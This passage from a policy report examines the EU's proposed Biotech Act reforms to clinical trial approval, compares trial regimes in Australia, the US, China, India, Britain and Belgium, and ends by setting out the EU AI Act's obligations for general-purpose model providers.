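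The Act would also give the reporting member state more power. That state's ethics committee would join the shared scientific review, and other countries could raise concerns about that review only on limited grounds. They could also rely on the reporting state's ethics review for the parts of Part II that are the same everywhere, such as the general explanation of the drug in a consent form. These changes are aimed at the repeated ethics reviews and could save more time than shorter deadlines.

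Leaving the review to the reporting member state would also mean fewer independent reviewers. Having eight countries review a trial makes delay likely, but it also makes it likely that somebody notices a mistake. If each country independently has a 20% chance of spotting a subtle flaw, there is an 83% chance that at least one of the eight will spot it, compared with 20% for one country alone. In practice the difference would be smaller, because reviewers share training and blind spots, and may read less carefully when they know that seven others are reading too. The trials in London and Rennes each ran at a single site, so no second country would have reviewed them. Still, a country that wants to rely on its neighbour's review ought to know how good that review is.

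The plan to abolish the 50 extra days for gene and cell therapies deserves more caution than the rest. Sidley attributes the plan to regulators' greater experience with these products, but the Regulation provides those days for consulting outside experts, and after the London accident the British regulator concluded that the riskiest first-in-human trials needed such consultation. A shorter extension, only for types of therapy never before given to humans, would remove most of the delay and keep the protection where it matters most.

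At the other end of the scale, the Act would introduce "minimal-intervention" trials, which use approved medicines in their approved way, as in the Commission's old example of two licensed drugs and a few extra blood pressure readings. These trials would need an ethics review but no authorisation from the regulator. The change would help some of the hospitals that the Directive hurt most. But a trial of a shorter course of chemotherapy often departs from the approved use, so many of the treatment studies that German childhood cancer specialists gave up would still need full authorisation.

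Sponsors could also make unrelated changes to a trial at the same time, use electronic consent, and rely on one EU legal basis for handling participants' data. Member states could no longer add their own conditions, such as a further consent requirement. The EU's data protection authorities broadly supported the aims in March 2026, but wanted clearer limits on how long sponsors keep the data and on its reuse in other research. They also asked that researchers replace names with codes unless they need to identify people directly.

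One proposal offers companies an incentive instead of changing the trial rules. Some biotechnology medicines would receive an extra 12 months of patent-like protection if the company ran multinational trials in the EU and carried out at least one manufacturing step there. For a successful drug, an extra year without competitors could be worth far more than any saving on paperwork, so the proposal might keep some trials in Europe. However, patients and health insurers would pay for it through higher prices.

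### How much would it bring back?

The Commission published the proposal without an impact assessment, as Sidley notes, and produced a supporting staff document only in May 2026. In slides from June, the Commission predicts 10–30% more trials in the EU, 16,500–49,500 additional jobs and economic gains of €3.6–10.7 billion a year from company trials.

The top of each range is three times the bottom, so the economic figures seem to be the predicted increase in trials converted into jobs and euros, not separate estimates. According to the slides, the estimated impact on competitiveness comes from a survey of industry, academics and member states. Industry and academic sponsors want a lighter law, and the member states' agencies would have to run it. Their guess may be right, but it isn't a measurement. IQVIA's finding that slow approval is not the main difference between Europe and the United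 States suggests a figure nearer the bottom of the range.

The Commission also predicts large savings for sponsors, of €1.5–3.1 billion a year directly and the same again indirectly. In 2012 it estimated that complying with the Directive, including the paperwork, cost about €2.5 billion a year in total. Prices have risen since then, but the upper estimate still implies that the Act would remove most of the burden, even though the Act would leave much of the system in place.

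### Objections and progress through Brussels

Industry's main complaint about the trial provisions is that they do not go far enough. *Euro Roundup*, published by RAPS, a professional association for regulatory staff, reports that EFPIA has asked lawmakers to cut approval times further than the Commission proposed. EFPIA's *Strengthening Europe's biotechnology ecosystem through a competitive and coherent Biotech Act* calls the trial provisions essential.

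The practical difficulty for ethics committees is time. All of them would routinely have to work to the compressed schedule that a few now follow for FAST-EU trials, and many members review trials alongside a hospital job. National agencies would also have deadlines three or four weeks shorter, and unless governments hire more assessors, the agencies may have to cut something else.

The trial rules are in the same proposed regulation as the extra year of protection, so a dispute over one can delay the other. The extra year is part of a more contentious argument about drug prices. EU health ministers disagreed over it in June 2026, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026).

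Governments were still working through the details of the trial rules in the summer. An agenda from the Council of the EU (2026) set aside two days in July for national officials to go through the main articles, after a briefing on FAST-EU, and gave them until 17 July to propose amendments. In the European Parliament, the two lead negotiators presented their draft on 16 June, according to AseBio (2026), Spain's biotechnology association. Other members then proposed hundreds of changes, including those published in the European Parliament's *Amendments 603-857*.

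A companion law on genetically modified microbes and the processing of organs has moved faster. *GM microbes* (2026), by Save Our Seeds, a group that campaigns against the changes, reports that Parliament adopted its position in November and that talks with governments are due to start on 7 December. The clinical trial rules are in the separate regulation, which had not become law by early December 2026, so the companion law's progress does not advance them.

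In the meantime, an EU scheme that advises sponsors on their trials, which began as a pilot in 2024, is becoming permanent (Beaney, 2026, *EU clinical trial advice pilot becomes permanent*). The Commission has also approved €1.8 million for national authorities to help academic sponsors prepare applications. That would cover the legal and administrative costs of only nine early cancer trials, at Berdel's estimate of €200,000 each. Italy's experience suggests that academic research responds to money, but to much larger sums than this.

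### The 2030 targets

The EU's target of 500 additional multinational trials by the end of 2030 works out at 25 a quarter. In the first quarter of 2026 the EU authorised 19 more than its historical average, according to the EMA. That is close to the necessary pace, but it is weak evidence that the reforms are working. The baseline is about 900 trials a year, or 225 a quarter. If the numbers varied only by chance around that average, a surplus of 19 or more would still occur in about one quarter in nine. The EMA says preliminary figures after March show further increases, and several such quarters in a row would be much stronger evidence.

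The other target, for 66% of trials to start recruiting within 200 days of the application, is much further off. Faster approval should help. Approval takes 113 days on average, which leaves a sponsor 87 days to finish its hospital contracts, deliver the drug and enrol a patient. If approval took 75 days, the sponsor would have 125 days for these steps.

That may not be enough if hospitals are slow. In the Naples study, signing an agreement with a hospital took a median of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, after the ethics committee approved the trial. A sponsor facing the same wait would miss the 200-day target under the current average, and under the Biotech Act's limit it would have 15 days left to find its first patient. Sponsors can shorten the wait by negotiating contracts during the review, but none of the Act's main changes to the trial rules sets a deadline for hospitals.

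## What did other countries change, and did it work?

Hospital contracts and slow recruitment also delay trials outside the EU, so other countries' reforms are a useful test of what faster approval can achieve by itself. Australia lets most trials start without a review by its national regulator. In the United States and China, a trial can go ahead if the regulator does not object by a set deadline. India tightened its rules in 2013 and relaxed some of them in 2019. The United Kingdom has merged its regulatory and ethics reviews.

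Most of these reforms shortened the wait for approval. It is harder to tell whether they attracted trials, because tax breaks, investment and the supply of new drugs changed as well. There is even less evidence on how they affected participants' safety.

### Australia leaves most of the science to ethics committees

Before Australia introduced its notification system at the start of the 1990s, the TGA had to approve every trial of an unapproved medicine, a category that includes licensed drugs being tested for a new use. Today the sponsor of lowagliflozin could send its protocol and animal data straight to an Australian ethics committee. Under the TGA's handbook for sponsors, the committee is responsible for judging the trial's design and risks as well as its ethics. The hospital then considers whether it has the staff, facilities and insurance to run the trial, according to *Navigating Australia’s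 clinical trial landscape*, a guide by the law firm Mallesons. Once the committee and the hospital have agreed, the sponsor only has to notify the TGA.

The TGA has no deadline for these trials because they can start without its approval. It can still ask questions, and for a first-in-human trial it may ask to see the protocol.

A separate approval scheme remains for riskier products, and an ethics committee that lacks the expertise to judge a drug can require the sponsor to use that scheme. Otherwise, the scheme is compulsory only for certain "Class 4 biologicals", the highest-risk group of products made from human cells or tissues or from live animal cells. These are exempt if earlier use in patients supports their safety, or if a comparable foreign regulator has approved a trial of the same product for an equivalent use.

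TGN1412, the antibody that injured six men in London, would not have needed approval under these rules. The handbook classes antibodies as medicines, so the sponsor and the ethics committee would have decided whether to seek approval. The committee might have sent the drug to the TGA, because the handbook recommends approval for novel treatments when little is known about their safety. But if the committee had found the animal results reassuring, as the reviewers in London did, it might have been the only independent reviewer of the science. The British regulator's extra review also missed the problem with the dosing plan, so it isn't obvious that Australia would have done worse.

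### How many trials Australia gained

The best early figures come from Banscott Health Consulting's *Report of the Review of Access to Unapproved Therapeutic Goods* (2005), which the TGA published. They cover medicines only.

| Year | Under the approval scheme | Notified trials | Sites in notified trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| 1991 | 42 | 63 | 155 |
| 1992 | 36 | 257 | 504 |
| 1995 | 29 | 391 | 997 |
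| 1998 | 6 | 560 | 1,830 |
| 2000 | 2 | 541 | 1,676 |

The number of trials probably grew by much less than the apparent tenfold in a decade, because one approval under the old scheme could cover any number of trials of the same product. If each of the 55 approvals in 1990 covered three trials, for example, the increase would be closer to threefold.

A comparison within the notification scheme avoids this problem. Notified trials roughly doubled between 1992 and 2000, growing about 10% a year. *Clinical trials of unapproved medicines in Australia* (Rankin, Mason and colleagues, 2006) reports that 739 trials started in the year to June 2005, which implies growth of about 7% a year after 2000. Hartmann found roughly the same rate for the United States in the decade to 2009. So notification may have given Australia a large one-off gain, after which its trial numbers grew about as fast as those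 of a competitor with a different system.

Australia also did not pull far ahead of Europe in the 1990s. The 2005 review compares Australia's 560 trials in 1998 with figures of 1,600 for the United Kingdom and 1,500 for France, which an Irish regulator presented in 1997. Using the review's population figures, that is about 29 trials per million people in both Australia and the United Kingdom, and 27 in France. The countries may have counted different things, but these figures do not suggest that notification had given Australia an unusually high rate of trials.

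Australia did better later. Cosmos' *The changing face of clinical trials* reports a study of more than 18,000 trials between 2006 and 2020, which found more trials per head in Australia than in France, Germany or the United States. But by then the European Directive was in force and Australia had started to subsidise research.

Sponsors valued the notification scheme. Industry submissions to the 2005 review described it as a key factor in many companies' decisions to invest in Australian research. *Big Risks From Quick Drug Trials (Australia)*, in the trade magazine In Vivo, credits the change with cutting approval from three years to three months. The three-year figure is hard to reconcile with the TGA's 2005 target of 50 working days for an approval, although the agency may have been much slower before the reform.

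### How much of Australia's appeal is money?

Australia introduced its current tax incentive for research in 2011, according to *Clinical trials*, a review by Australian lawyers (Madar, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2026). The incentive came too late to explain the growth of the 1990s, but it probably explains a good part of the country's appeal today, especially to small companies.

A company with a yearly turnover below A$20 million can get back up to 43.5% of its eligible research spending. It can be foreign-owned, and it doesn't have to keep its patents in Australia. If a small American firm sets up an eligible Australian company and spends A$3 million on a phase 1 trial there, it could receive up to A$1.3 million in cash. Larger companies get only a reduction in tax, which doesn't help in a year when they owe no tax.

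*Why More Biotechs Are Starting Trials In Australia* (Schell, 2025) describes two more attractions. The exchange rate gives American sponsors a cost advantage of 30–40%, and hospitals use a standard national contract, which avoids much of the legal negotiation that delays trials elsewhere. Schell's sources are an Australian hospital executive and a consultant to foreign sponsors, who both have reason to promote the country. The exchange-rate figure also assumes that a nurse or a hospital bed costs about as many Australian dollars in Sydney as American dollars in Boston.

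Speed may still be worth more than the rebate. A start-up that spends A$1 million a month on salaries and rent would save A$1.3 million by finishing about six weeks earlier. Schell's interviewees say most projects go from final protocol to first patient in two or three months. If the same trial would take six months longer to start in the United States, the time saved would be worth more than four times the rebate.

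Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing small companies with large ones before and after 2011. A sharp rise only among companies that qualify for the cash refund would suggest that the rebate caused it. Madar and colleagues say the incentive brought significant growth, but they do not make this comparison.

### The cost of relying on ethics committees

Notification moved most of the work of reviewing trials to hospital committees, which struggled to keep up. The 2005 review heard that committees wanted more guidance on assessing the science and received many more reports of serious adverse events than they could properly examine. Reviewers also worried that committees gave less attention to toxicology, the study of a drug's harmful effects, than to trial design.

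Australian trials that ran at several hospitals faced repeated reviews, as in Italy. Twenty submissions included complaints about delays in getting ethics approval, and different committees often imposed slightly different conditions. Australia has since built a system that lets public hospitals in participating states accept a single scientific and ethical review. The system resembles the EU's shared procedure, but it coordinates ethics committees instead of regulators.

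The review proposed that the TGA inspect more trials while they were running, in return for light checks beforehand. The TGA now has an inspection programme and can demand information about any trial under either scheme. Inspections are unlikely to stop a reckless first dose, but they could catch a hospital that enrols the wrong patients or fails to report injuries.

None of the submissions to the 2005 review gave specific evidence that trial standards or safety monitoring had declined. In Vivo also reports no major problems. This is mildly reassuring, but it is not a comparison of injury rates, and a country of Australia's size could easily go decades without a disaster even if its system were more dangerous. If it ran 100 phase 1 trials a year and one in 5,000 ended in disaster, the chance of no disaster in 20 years would be 67%. If notification doubled the risk, the chance would still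 be 45%.

### The American 30-day rule and the months around it

The American 30-day rule has not kept research at home. *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cooley, cites a 2010 finding by the US health department that more than half of trial sites were abroad and four-fifths of applications to sell a drug in the United States contained foreign data. The rule was already decades old by then, so a short approval deadline is not enough to keep trials in a country.

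One reason is that the FDA's 30-day review is a small part of the wait before a trial starts. Before filing, a sponsor can ask the FDA for a meeting about what the application should contain. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the US Department of Health and Human Services' plan for trial reform, says that sponsors file an average of 380 days after requesting that meeting. The FDA's 30 days are about 7% of the combined 410. Ethics review, contracts and other steps can then take up to 13 more months before the first patient enrols.

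Sponsors spend much of the 380 days on ordinary drug development, such as finishing animal studies and manufacturing the drug. But HHS believes some of the work is unnecessary, and blames the FDA for not explaining clearly what it needs. Some companies submit more than six months of data on the drug's stability in storage, although a phase 1 application only needs enough to cover the length of the trial. HHS estimates that sponsors could save up to 6–12 months by sending only what the FDA needs at that stage. That is many times more than the FDA could save by shortening its own review.

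Cooley quotes Martin Makary, then the head of the FDA, as saying that getting from the first request for advice to permission to start a trial takes about 380 days in the United States and 220 in China. HHS counts the 380 days only up to filing, which leaves out the FDA's 30-day review. If HHS is right and the Chinese figure includes China's review, the gap is about 190 days rather than 160. Either way, the FDA's 30-day review cannot account for most of the gap.

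The US government announced several remedies in June 2026. The FDA has opened a helpline for phase 1 sponsors and begun to specify which manufacturing data they can submit later. It plans to accept fewer animal studies when other evidence is good enough. It is also considering requiring a single ethics committee to review a trial for all its hospitals, as most federally funded American research already must. Dozens of committees may now review the same protocol, and some wait for the FDA's 30-day review period to end before they start. Running the ethics and FDA reviews at the same time would remove that delay and keep both checks.

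The most ambitious change is an FDA pilot for first-in-human trials, which accepted applications from 15 September to 30 October (FDA, 2026). Outside institutions, such as university hospitals and contract research companies, will help sponsors prepare their trial applications and advise on animal data, trial plans and manufacturing. The FDA will review each part as it arrives instead of waiting for the complete file. It hopes to find problems early enough for sponsors to fix them before the formal 30-day review starts.

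The FDA can still stop a trial, but the outside institutions' role will be delicate because they will help to write the applications they assess. In the London case, the immunologist who reassured the ethics committee wrote on the developer's headed paper. The FDA will need to treat the institutions' recommendations as advice from the sponsor's side, not as a second independent review.

The FDA's pilot has no results yet. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reports that the agency plans to choose the outside reviewers by the end of the year and receive the first trial applications in 2027. In November, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas said there was significant public interest in the pilot, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*.

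Some members of Congress want to go further and copy Australia. In February 2026 Senator Bill Cassidy proposed piloting faster clearance for low-risk phase 1 trials, and in May Representative Jake Auchincloss published a draft law that would have outside organisations oversee some early trials. A House committee has also encouraged the FDA to test an Australian-style notification system. None of this is law. The FDA's own review period accounts for so little of the delay that notification would save much less time than its supporters might expect, unless it also reduced the data that sponsors felt they had to collect.

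HHS compares countries mainly on speed and trial numbers. It does not say whether volunteers are injured more often in Australia or China than in the United States, which matters if the United States is going to adopt any of their rules.

### China's shorter clocks

China adopted tacit approval in 2018, when its drug regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, issued a notice allowing a trial to proceed if the agency raised no objection within 60 working days. ClinRegs, a US government guide to trial rules, still lists that notice as part of the legal basis for Chinese trials. China Daily (2025), which carries an explanation from the regulator, dates the system to 2019, when China wrote it into its drug law.

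Sixty working days are about 12 calendar weeks, so the Chinese limit was not short by American standards. The NMPA's average review now takes about 50 working days, or ten weeks. In 2025 the agency added a 30-working-day track, about six weeks, for some innovative drugs. That is close to the 47 calendar days the Biotech Act would allow for a European trial when regulators have no questions.

MedPath's *China Proposes 30-Day Review Pathway for Innovative Drug Clinical Trials Nationwide* describes the draft of the new track, which followed a pilot in Beijing and Shanghai. A drug could qualify if it was a national priority, was for children or people with a rare disease, or was part of a trial running in several countries at once. The last condition targets research that companies could easily place elsewhere. HHS says that Chinese applicants must also commit to starting their trial within 12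 weeks, which the 30-day rule does not require of American sponsors.

Company trials in China nearly doubled between 2018 and 2023. Tacit approval may have helped, but trial numbers there were already growing fast long before 2018. China also cleared a backlog of applications after reforms in 2015, invested heavily in biotechnology and expanded public insurance for new drugs. Comparing trial counts before and after 2018 cannot show how much each of these changes contributed.

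Chinese hospitals and sponsors have saved much more time by starting trials faster after approval than the new six-week review track can save. The average time from approval to first patient fell by roughly four months to 6.8 months, according to an official report for 2025 summarised by Cisema, a consultancy. A drug that moves from the average ten-week review to the new track saves about one month.

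New-drug trials in China grew by 18% in 2025, but the 30-day track started too late in the year to explain much of that. Chinese sponsors ran 93% of all registered trials, so most of the growth can't be foreign research that moved there to avoid stricter rules.

However, foreign companies can benefit from Chinese trials without running them. An American company that buys a drug after a Chinese firm has tested it does not need to run the first trial at home, and no registry would record this as a trial that moved. According to HHS, global companies spent more than $137 billion in 2025 on licences for drugs and other assets from China, though such totals often include payments that depend on later success and may never be made.

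China also allows researchers to begin some studies of cell and gene therapies if they have an interest and funding. These therapies are among the treatments most likely to need the regulator's approval in Australia. HHS says China's flexibility comes with "tradeoffs around oversight and quality control". The NMPA (2025) says the faster track for ordinary applications encourages companies, investigators and ethics committees to work together earlier and control risks better. That may be true, but the regulator is describing its own reform, and its account doesn't measure injuries.

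### India tightened its rules after abuses

India's experience is the closest parallel to Europe's, because India added procedures quickly and then tried to fix them. Serious abuses led to the new procedures. *Accounting for EU external effects* (van Kolfschooten, Parwani and Perehudoff, 2026) describes studies of cervical cancer screening in which women in the comparison groups were not screened, although effective methods existed. The studies also lacked informed consent and escaped legal oversight.

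In 2013, in a case brought by a health-rights group, India's Supreme Court criticised the regulator, told the government to re-examine trials the regulator had already approved, and required researchers to record participants' consent on video. The same year, the government made sponsors pay for the medical care of injured participants and compensate them or their families for injuries and deaths caused by a trial.

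The compensation rule was unusually broad. A sponsor could be liable if the drug simply failed to work, or if a patient got worse on a placebo. A trial exists to find out whether a drug works, so some sponsors faced costs they could not predict or easily insure against. The government narrowed the rule in 2014.

Yearly approvals fell from about 500 in 2010 to around 100 in 2013. Published counts differ, but all show a steep fall. Approvals had already dropped below 300 by 2012, before the new rules, probably because public criticism had made both the regulator and sponsors more cautious. The court and the compensation rule could therefore have caused at most the later part of the decline.

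India replaced its trial rules in 2019. For a drug discovered and developed in India, a sponsor can now assume approval if the regulator doesn't respond within 30 working days. The regulator has 90 working days to decide on other drugs. The new rules still require compensation and free medical care for injuries, and ethics committees must still register. They require video recording of consent only for vulnerable participants in trials of new drugs.

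The government sensibly kept the measures that directly help injured participants and reduced the waiting time and the most routine record-keeping. But the shorter wait favours Indian companies, and a developer's nationality is a poor guide to a drug's risk. A rise in approvals after 2019 would also be hard to interpret because the pandemic began less than a year after the change.

The number of approvals is weak evidence of whether participants became safer. Fewer trials will mean fewer injuries, even if each trial is just as dangerous as before. A fair comparison would need the number of injuries caused by trial drugs per thousand participants, with separate figures for healthy volunteers and seriously ill patients.

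### Britain merges its reviews

Applications to run trials in Britain fell in the 2000s, and the number of company trials fell again between 2018 and 2023, before the latest reform. The regulator, the MHRA, built up a serious backlog of applications in 2023.

Britain had already begun to combine its regulatory and ethics reviews. A sponsor now makes one application, which the MHRA and an ethics committee consider at the same time before issuing a single decision. This became the normal route in 2022. In 2023 the MHRA introduced a notification scheme for some lower-risk trials, mostly of drugs that doctors already used. It aimed to respond within 14 days, but the sponsor still needed an ethics committee's approval.

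New regulations put the combined review into law from 28 April 2026. Madar and colleagues report that the reviewers have 30 days to assess an application and 10 days to assess an amended one. A sponsor that has to answer questions should therefore wait no more than 40 days for the reviewers, plus its own time to reply. The comparable European limit is 106 days, but that includes the sponsor's time and covers trials in several countries. A reform that works for one country's regulator may be much slower when eight regulators are involved.

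The combined review keeps both sets of reviewers. Britain lost some protection when officials told ethics committees that they could leave drug safety to the MHRA. The combined review could restore part of that protection if committees use the shared application to ask about dosing as well as consent.

It is too early to say whether the new regulations have brought trials back. They had been in force for only about seven months by early December 2026, and the limits they set are maximums, not measured approval times. The earlier reforms are also hard to judge. Any improvement in approval times after 2023 would partly reflect the end of the backlog, and more trials could start because hospitals had recovered from the pandemic. A useful test would compare how long similar trials take to enrol their first patient in Britain and in Switzerland, which also slowed after 2021 but did not make the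 same changes.

### Belgium's fast lane under the Directive

Belgium shows that a country could review trials quickly within the EU's system. The Directive set a 60-day limit, but member states were free to decide sooner. Belgium's 2004 law gave reviewers 15 days for a phase 1 trial at a single site and 28 days for most other trials. The ethics committee and the regulator reviewed each trial at the same time.

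The short national deadline kept every review that the Directive required and suited the trials that companies can most easily move. A phase 1 unit in Antwerp competes with units in London or Melbourne for trials in healthy volunteers. A short deadline in one country helps a large phase 3 trial much less, because the sponsor still has to wait for approval from the slowest of the other countries involved.

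However, the shortest limit, fifteen days, applied to trials that give a drug to people for the first time. That leaves reviewers even less time to find an independent specialist for an unusual drug than the British reviewers of TGN1412 had. A safer version would keep the short limit for familiar types of drug and let reviewers pause the countdown when they need outside advice.

Hartmann's study of six countries did not include Belgium, so it cannot show whether Belgium did better than Germany or France at keeping early trials. Even if Belgium did, fast review would not be the only explanation. The country has large drug companies and experienced phase 1 units, which would attract trials even if review were slower. Its law shows that fast review was possible under the Directive, but is weaker evidence that fast review attracted trials. Italy gained academic trials under the same Directive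 mainly by paying for them.

The table compares the six systems. "Silence" means the regulator gives no answer. All six require an ethics committee's approval, whatever the regulator does.

| Country | Who reviews the science first | Effect of silence | Time limit | Trial numbers | Evidence on safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Ethics committee; the TGA for some high-risk products | A notified trial can start | None for notified trials | Notified trials rose from 257 in 1992 to 541 in 2000 | No decline reported to the 2005 review, but no comparison of injury rates |
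| United States | FDA | Trial can start | 30 days | More than half of trial sites were abroad by 2010 | HHS compares speed, not injuries |
| China | NMPA | Trial can start | 60 working days, or 30 for some innovative drugs | Company trials rose from 727 in 2018 to 1,412 in 2023 | The regulator's assurances, without injury rates |
| India | National regulator | Trial can start if the drug was developed in India | 30 working days for Indian drugs, 90 for others | Approvals fell from about 500 in 2010 to around 100 in 2013 | Serious abuses before the reforms; approval counts cannot show the effect on injuries |
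| United Kingdom | MHRA and ethics committee together | Most trials must wait | 30 days, plus 10 for an amended application | Company trials fell by 23% from 2018 to 2023, before the new law | Too early to judge the 2026 rules |
| Belgium, under the Directive | Regulator and ethics committee in parallel | Ordinary trials could start with ethics approval | 15 days for single-site phase 1, 28 for most others | Not covered by Hartmann's count | Both reviews kept; effect on injuries unknown |

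## Do safety rules bind the place of research or the market for its product?

Sponsors can choose among these national systems because trial authorisation is a place-of-conduct rule, which covers only trials run in the country that imposes it. If lowagliflozin's sponsor moves the drug's phase 1 trial from Lyon to Melbourne, it lawfully avoids the French regulator and ethics committee, as well as the EU's deadlines and insurance rules.

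Market-access rules are harder to avoid. The sponsor needs approval to sell lowagliflozin in Europe or the United States, wherever it tested the drug. Regulators can use that requirement to set conditions for research they have no power to authorise or stop.

### What foreign trials have to show

American rules allow the FDA to approve a drug on foreign evidence alone. The results must apply to American patients and medical practice, and the investigators must be recognised as competent. The FDA must also be able to check the data, by visiting the trial sites if necessary. A foreign trial that did not go through the FDA's application process must have followed good clinical practice, including informed consent and independent ethics review.

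The EU requires foreign trials to follow equivalent ethical principles when their results support an application to sell a drug. The Regulation sets a similar condition when a sponsor uses foreign results to support a new trial in Europe. If the foreign trial is recent, the sponsor must also have entered it in a public registry before it began.

The sponsor in Melbourne therefore avoids the French procedure but still has a reason to meet similar standards. That reason is weaker in early research. Most drugs that start phase 1 fail before anyone applies to sell them, so the regulators who decide on sales will never review their trials. Still, sponsors don't know at the start which drugs will succeed, so most will probably try to keep their data usable. But a company that plans to sell only in its home country has no such incentive, and a review years later cannot protect a volunteer from a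 reckless first dose.

### The sintilimab decision

In February 2022, an FDA advisory committee considered sintilimab, a drug that helps the immune system attack tumours. The Chinese company Innovent and its American partner, Eli Lilly, wanted to sell it in the United States for a common type of lung cancer. Their main trial had 397 patients, all in China. Patients who received sintilimab with chemotherapy went a median of 8.9 months before their cancer progressed or they died, compared with 5.0 months on chemotherapy alone.

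The FDA's main concern was whether these results were relevant to American patients. By then, American doctors usually gave such patients a similar immune drug along with chemotherapy, which earlier trials had shown prolonged survival. A comparison with chemotherapy alone could not show whether sintilimab was as good as this usual treatment. In addition, the trial's main measure was the time until the cancer progressed, not how long patients lived.

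The committee voted 14 to 1 that the companies should first run another trial to show that the results applied in the United States. In March the FDA declined to approve the drug. It recommended a multinational trial comparing sintilimab with standard treatment and measuring survival.

The FDA had no say over whether Innovent could run its trial in China, but it could still demand different research by refusing to let the drug be sold in the United States. The refusal came too late to affect the treatment of the 397 patients. Lilly had planned to charge less than its competitors, so American patients and insurers lost a cheaper drug that may have worked as well.

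The FDA does not always require trials in American patients. In October 2023 it approved toripalimab, a similar Chinese drug, for a cancer of the upper throat, based on trials in Asia. That cancer is rare in the United States, and the FDA had not yet approved any drug of this kind for it.

### Checking research on another continent

Distance makes it harder to check foreign research and manufacturing. The FDA had aimed to decide on toripalimab by December 2022, but pandemic travel restrictions kept its inspectors out of China, and the agency approved the drug ten months late. It could keep the drug off the market while it waited, but a regulator that has already allowed a product to be sold has less time to find a problem before it harms someone.

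Inspections are rare even in normal times. The US health department's 2010 review of foreign trials found that the FDA had inspected 0.7% of foreign sites in a year, compared with 1.9% of American ones. At that rate, a foreign site in a three-year trial would have had about a 2% chance of being inspected. But the FDA does not choose sites at random, and can concentrate on those that matter most to an application.

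Problems can therefore last for years. In 2014 French inspectors visited GVK Biosciences, a contract research company in Hyderabad, and found that staff had manipulated heart recordings in studies of generic drugs, apparently for at least five years. The EMA recommended suspending about 700 products, counting each form and strength separately. Many were already on sale in Europe, though the agency had no evidence that they had harmed anyone.

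### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The AI Act treats general-purpose models much more like drugs for sale than like drug trials. Its duties fall on the provider, the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. These duties apply wherever the provider is located and whether or not users pay. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, also concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

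The EU amended the Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the text, shows that lawmakers postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but kept the main duties for models. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must:

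- keep technical documentation on the model and on how the provider trained and tested it, and hand it to regulators on request;
- give information about the model to companies that build products on it;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

The technical file must cover details including the model's architecture, training data sources, computing power and energy use. Providers do not have to keep this file or inform companies that build on the model if they release it under a free and open licence and make its inner workings public. This exemption does not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk.

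The Act presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add other models, taking into account factors such as how many businesses use them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, providers of these models must also:

- evaluate them with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model behave dangerously;
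- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack.

These duties require more than documents, although the provider must document much of the work. A company with a complete file on a dangerous model, much like the file the sponsor of TGN1412 had on a dangerous drug, would still break the law if it did not reduce the risk.

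Under the Act, a provider must notify the Commission that its model has crossed the threshold, but it does not have to wait for a reply or approval before releasing the model. This is closer to Australia's notification system for trials than to the EU's authorisation system, so a backlog at the regulator should not hold up a release. Providers also deal mainly with one regulator, the Commission's AI Office, whereas sponsors under the Directive had to file in every country.

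### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act does not specify how many tests are enough or what counts as "without undue delay". The Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* (2025). The Code supplies much of the missing detail. A provider that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way to comply.

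The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it write a framework explaining how they will measure risks and which level they consider unacceptable. They must examine at least four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, loss of human control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people.

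When the company releases a model, it gives the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It normally also has to involve outside evaluators. It has two days to file a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Under the Directive, sponsors had seven days to report an unexpected fatal or life-threatening drug reaction.

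Meta refused to sign the Code, as PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have adopted at least parts of it, according to Hajdari's *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*. Meta still has the same legal duties, but it can choose how to show that it meets them.

### When do the duties begin?

The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model's release, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts models built and used solely for scientific research. The Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the law should respect scientific freedom and not undermine research.

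However, some duties cover the period before release. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. A company usually knows before a large training run begins how much computing power it will use. The duty to assess systemic risks also covers risks from the model's development. The law firm Freshfields notes that, according to the preamble, providers of systemic-risk models should assess risks and keep the model secure throughout its lifecycle. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), quoted by PPC Land, treat this lifecycle as beginning with the large pre-training run, the first and usually largest stage of training.

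These provisions are easiest to reconcile if a company planning to sell a model in Europe has to prepare for its duties from the start of training, but generally becomes the model's provider only by offering it there. If the company trains a model in California and never offers it in Europe, the main duties never apply. A company could also cite the research exemption to object to an early request from the AI Office, and the EU's courts might have to settle the dispute.

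The rules are less clear when a laboratory uses a model internally but does not release it. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own product or service. It makes an exception for purely internal uses that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but not for models with systemic risk. The Act also counts an AI system as "put into service" when a company supplies it for its own use in the EU.

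Together, these provisions suggest that a provider may already have duties for a very capable model that only its staff in Paris use. But the Act's basic definition of placing a model on the market requires the provider to supply it for distribution or use on the EU market as part of a commercial activity, and a laboratory could reasonably argue that use by its own staff does not meet that definition.

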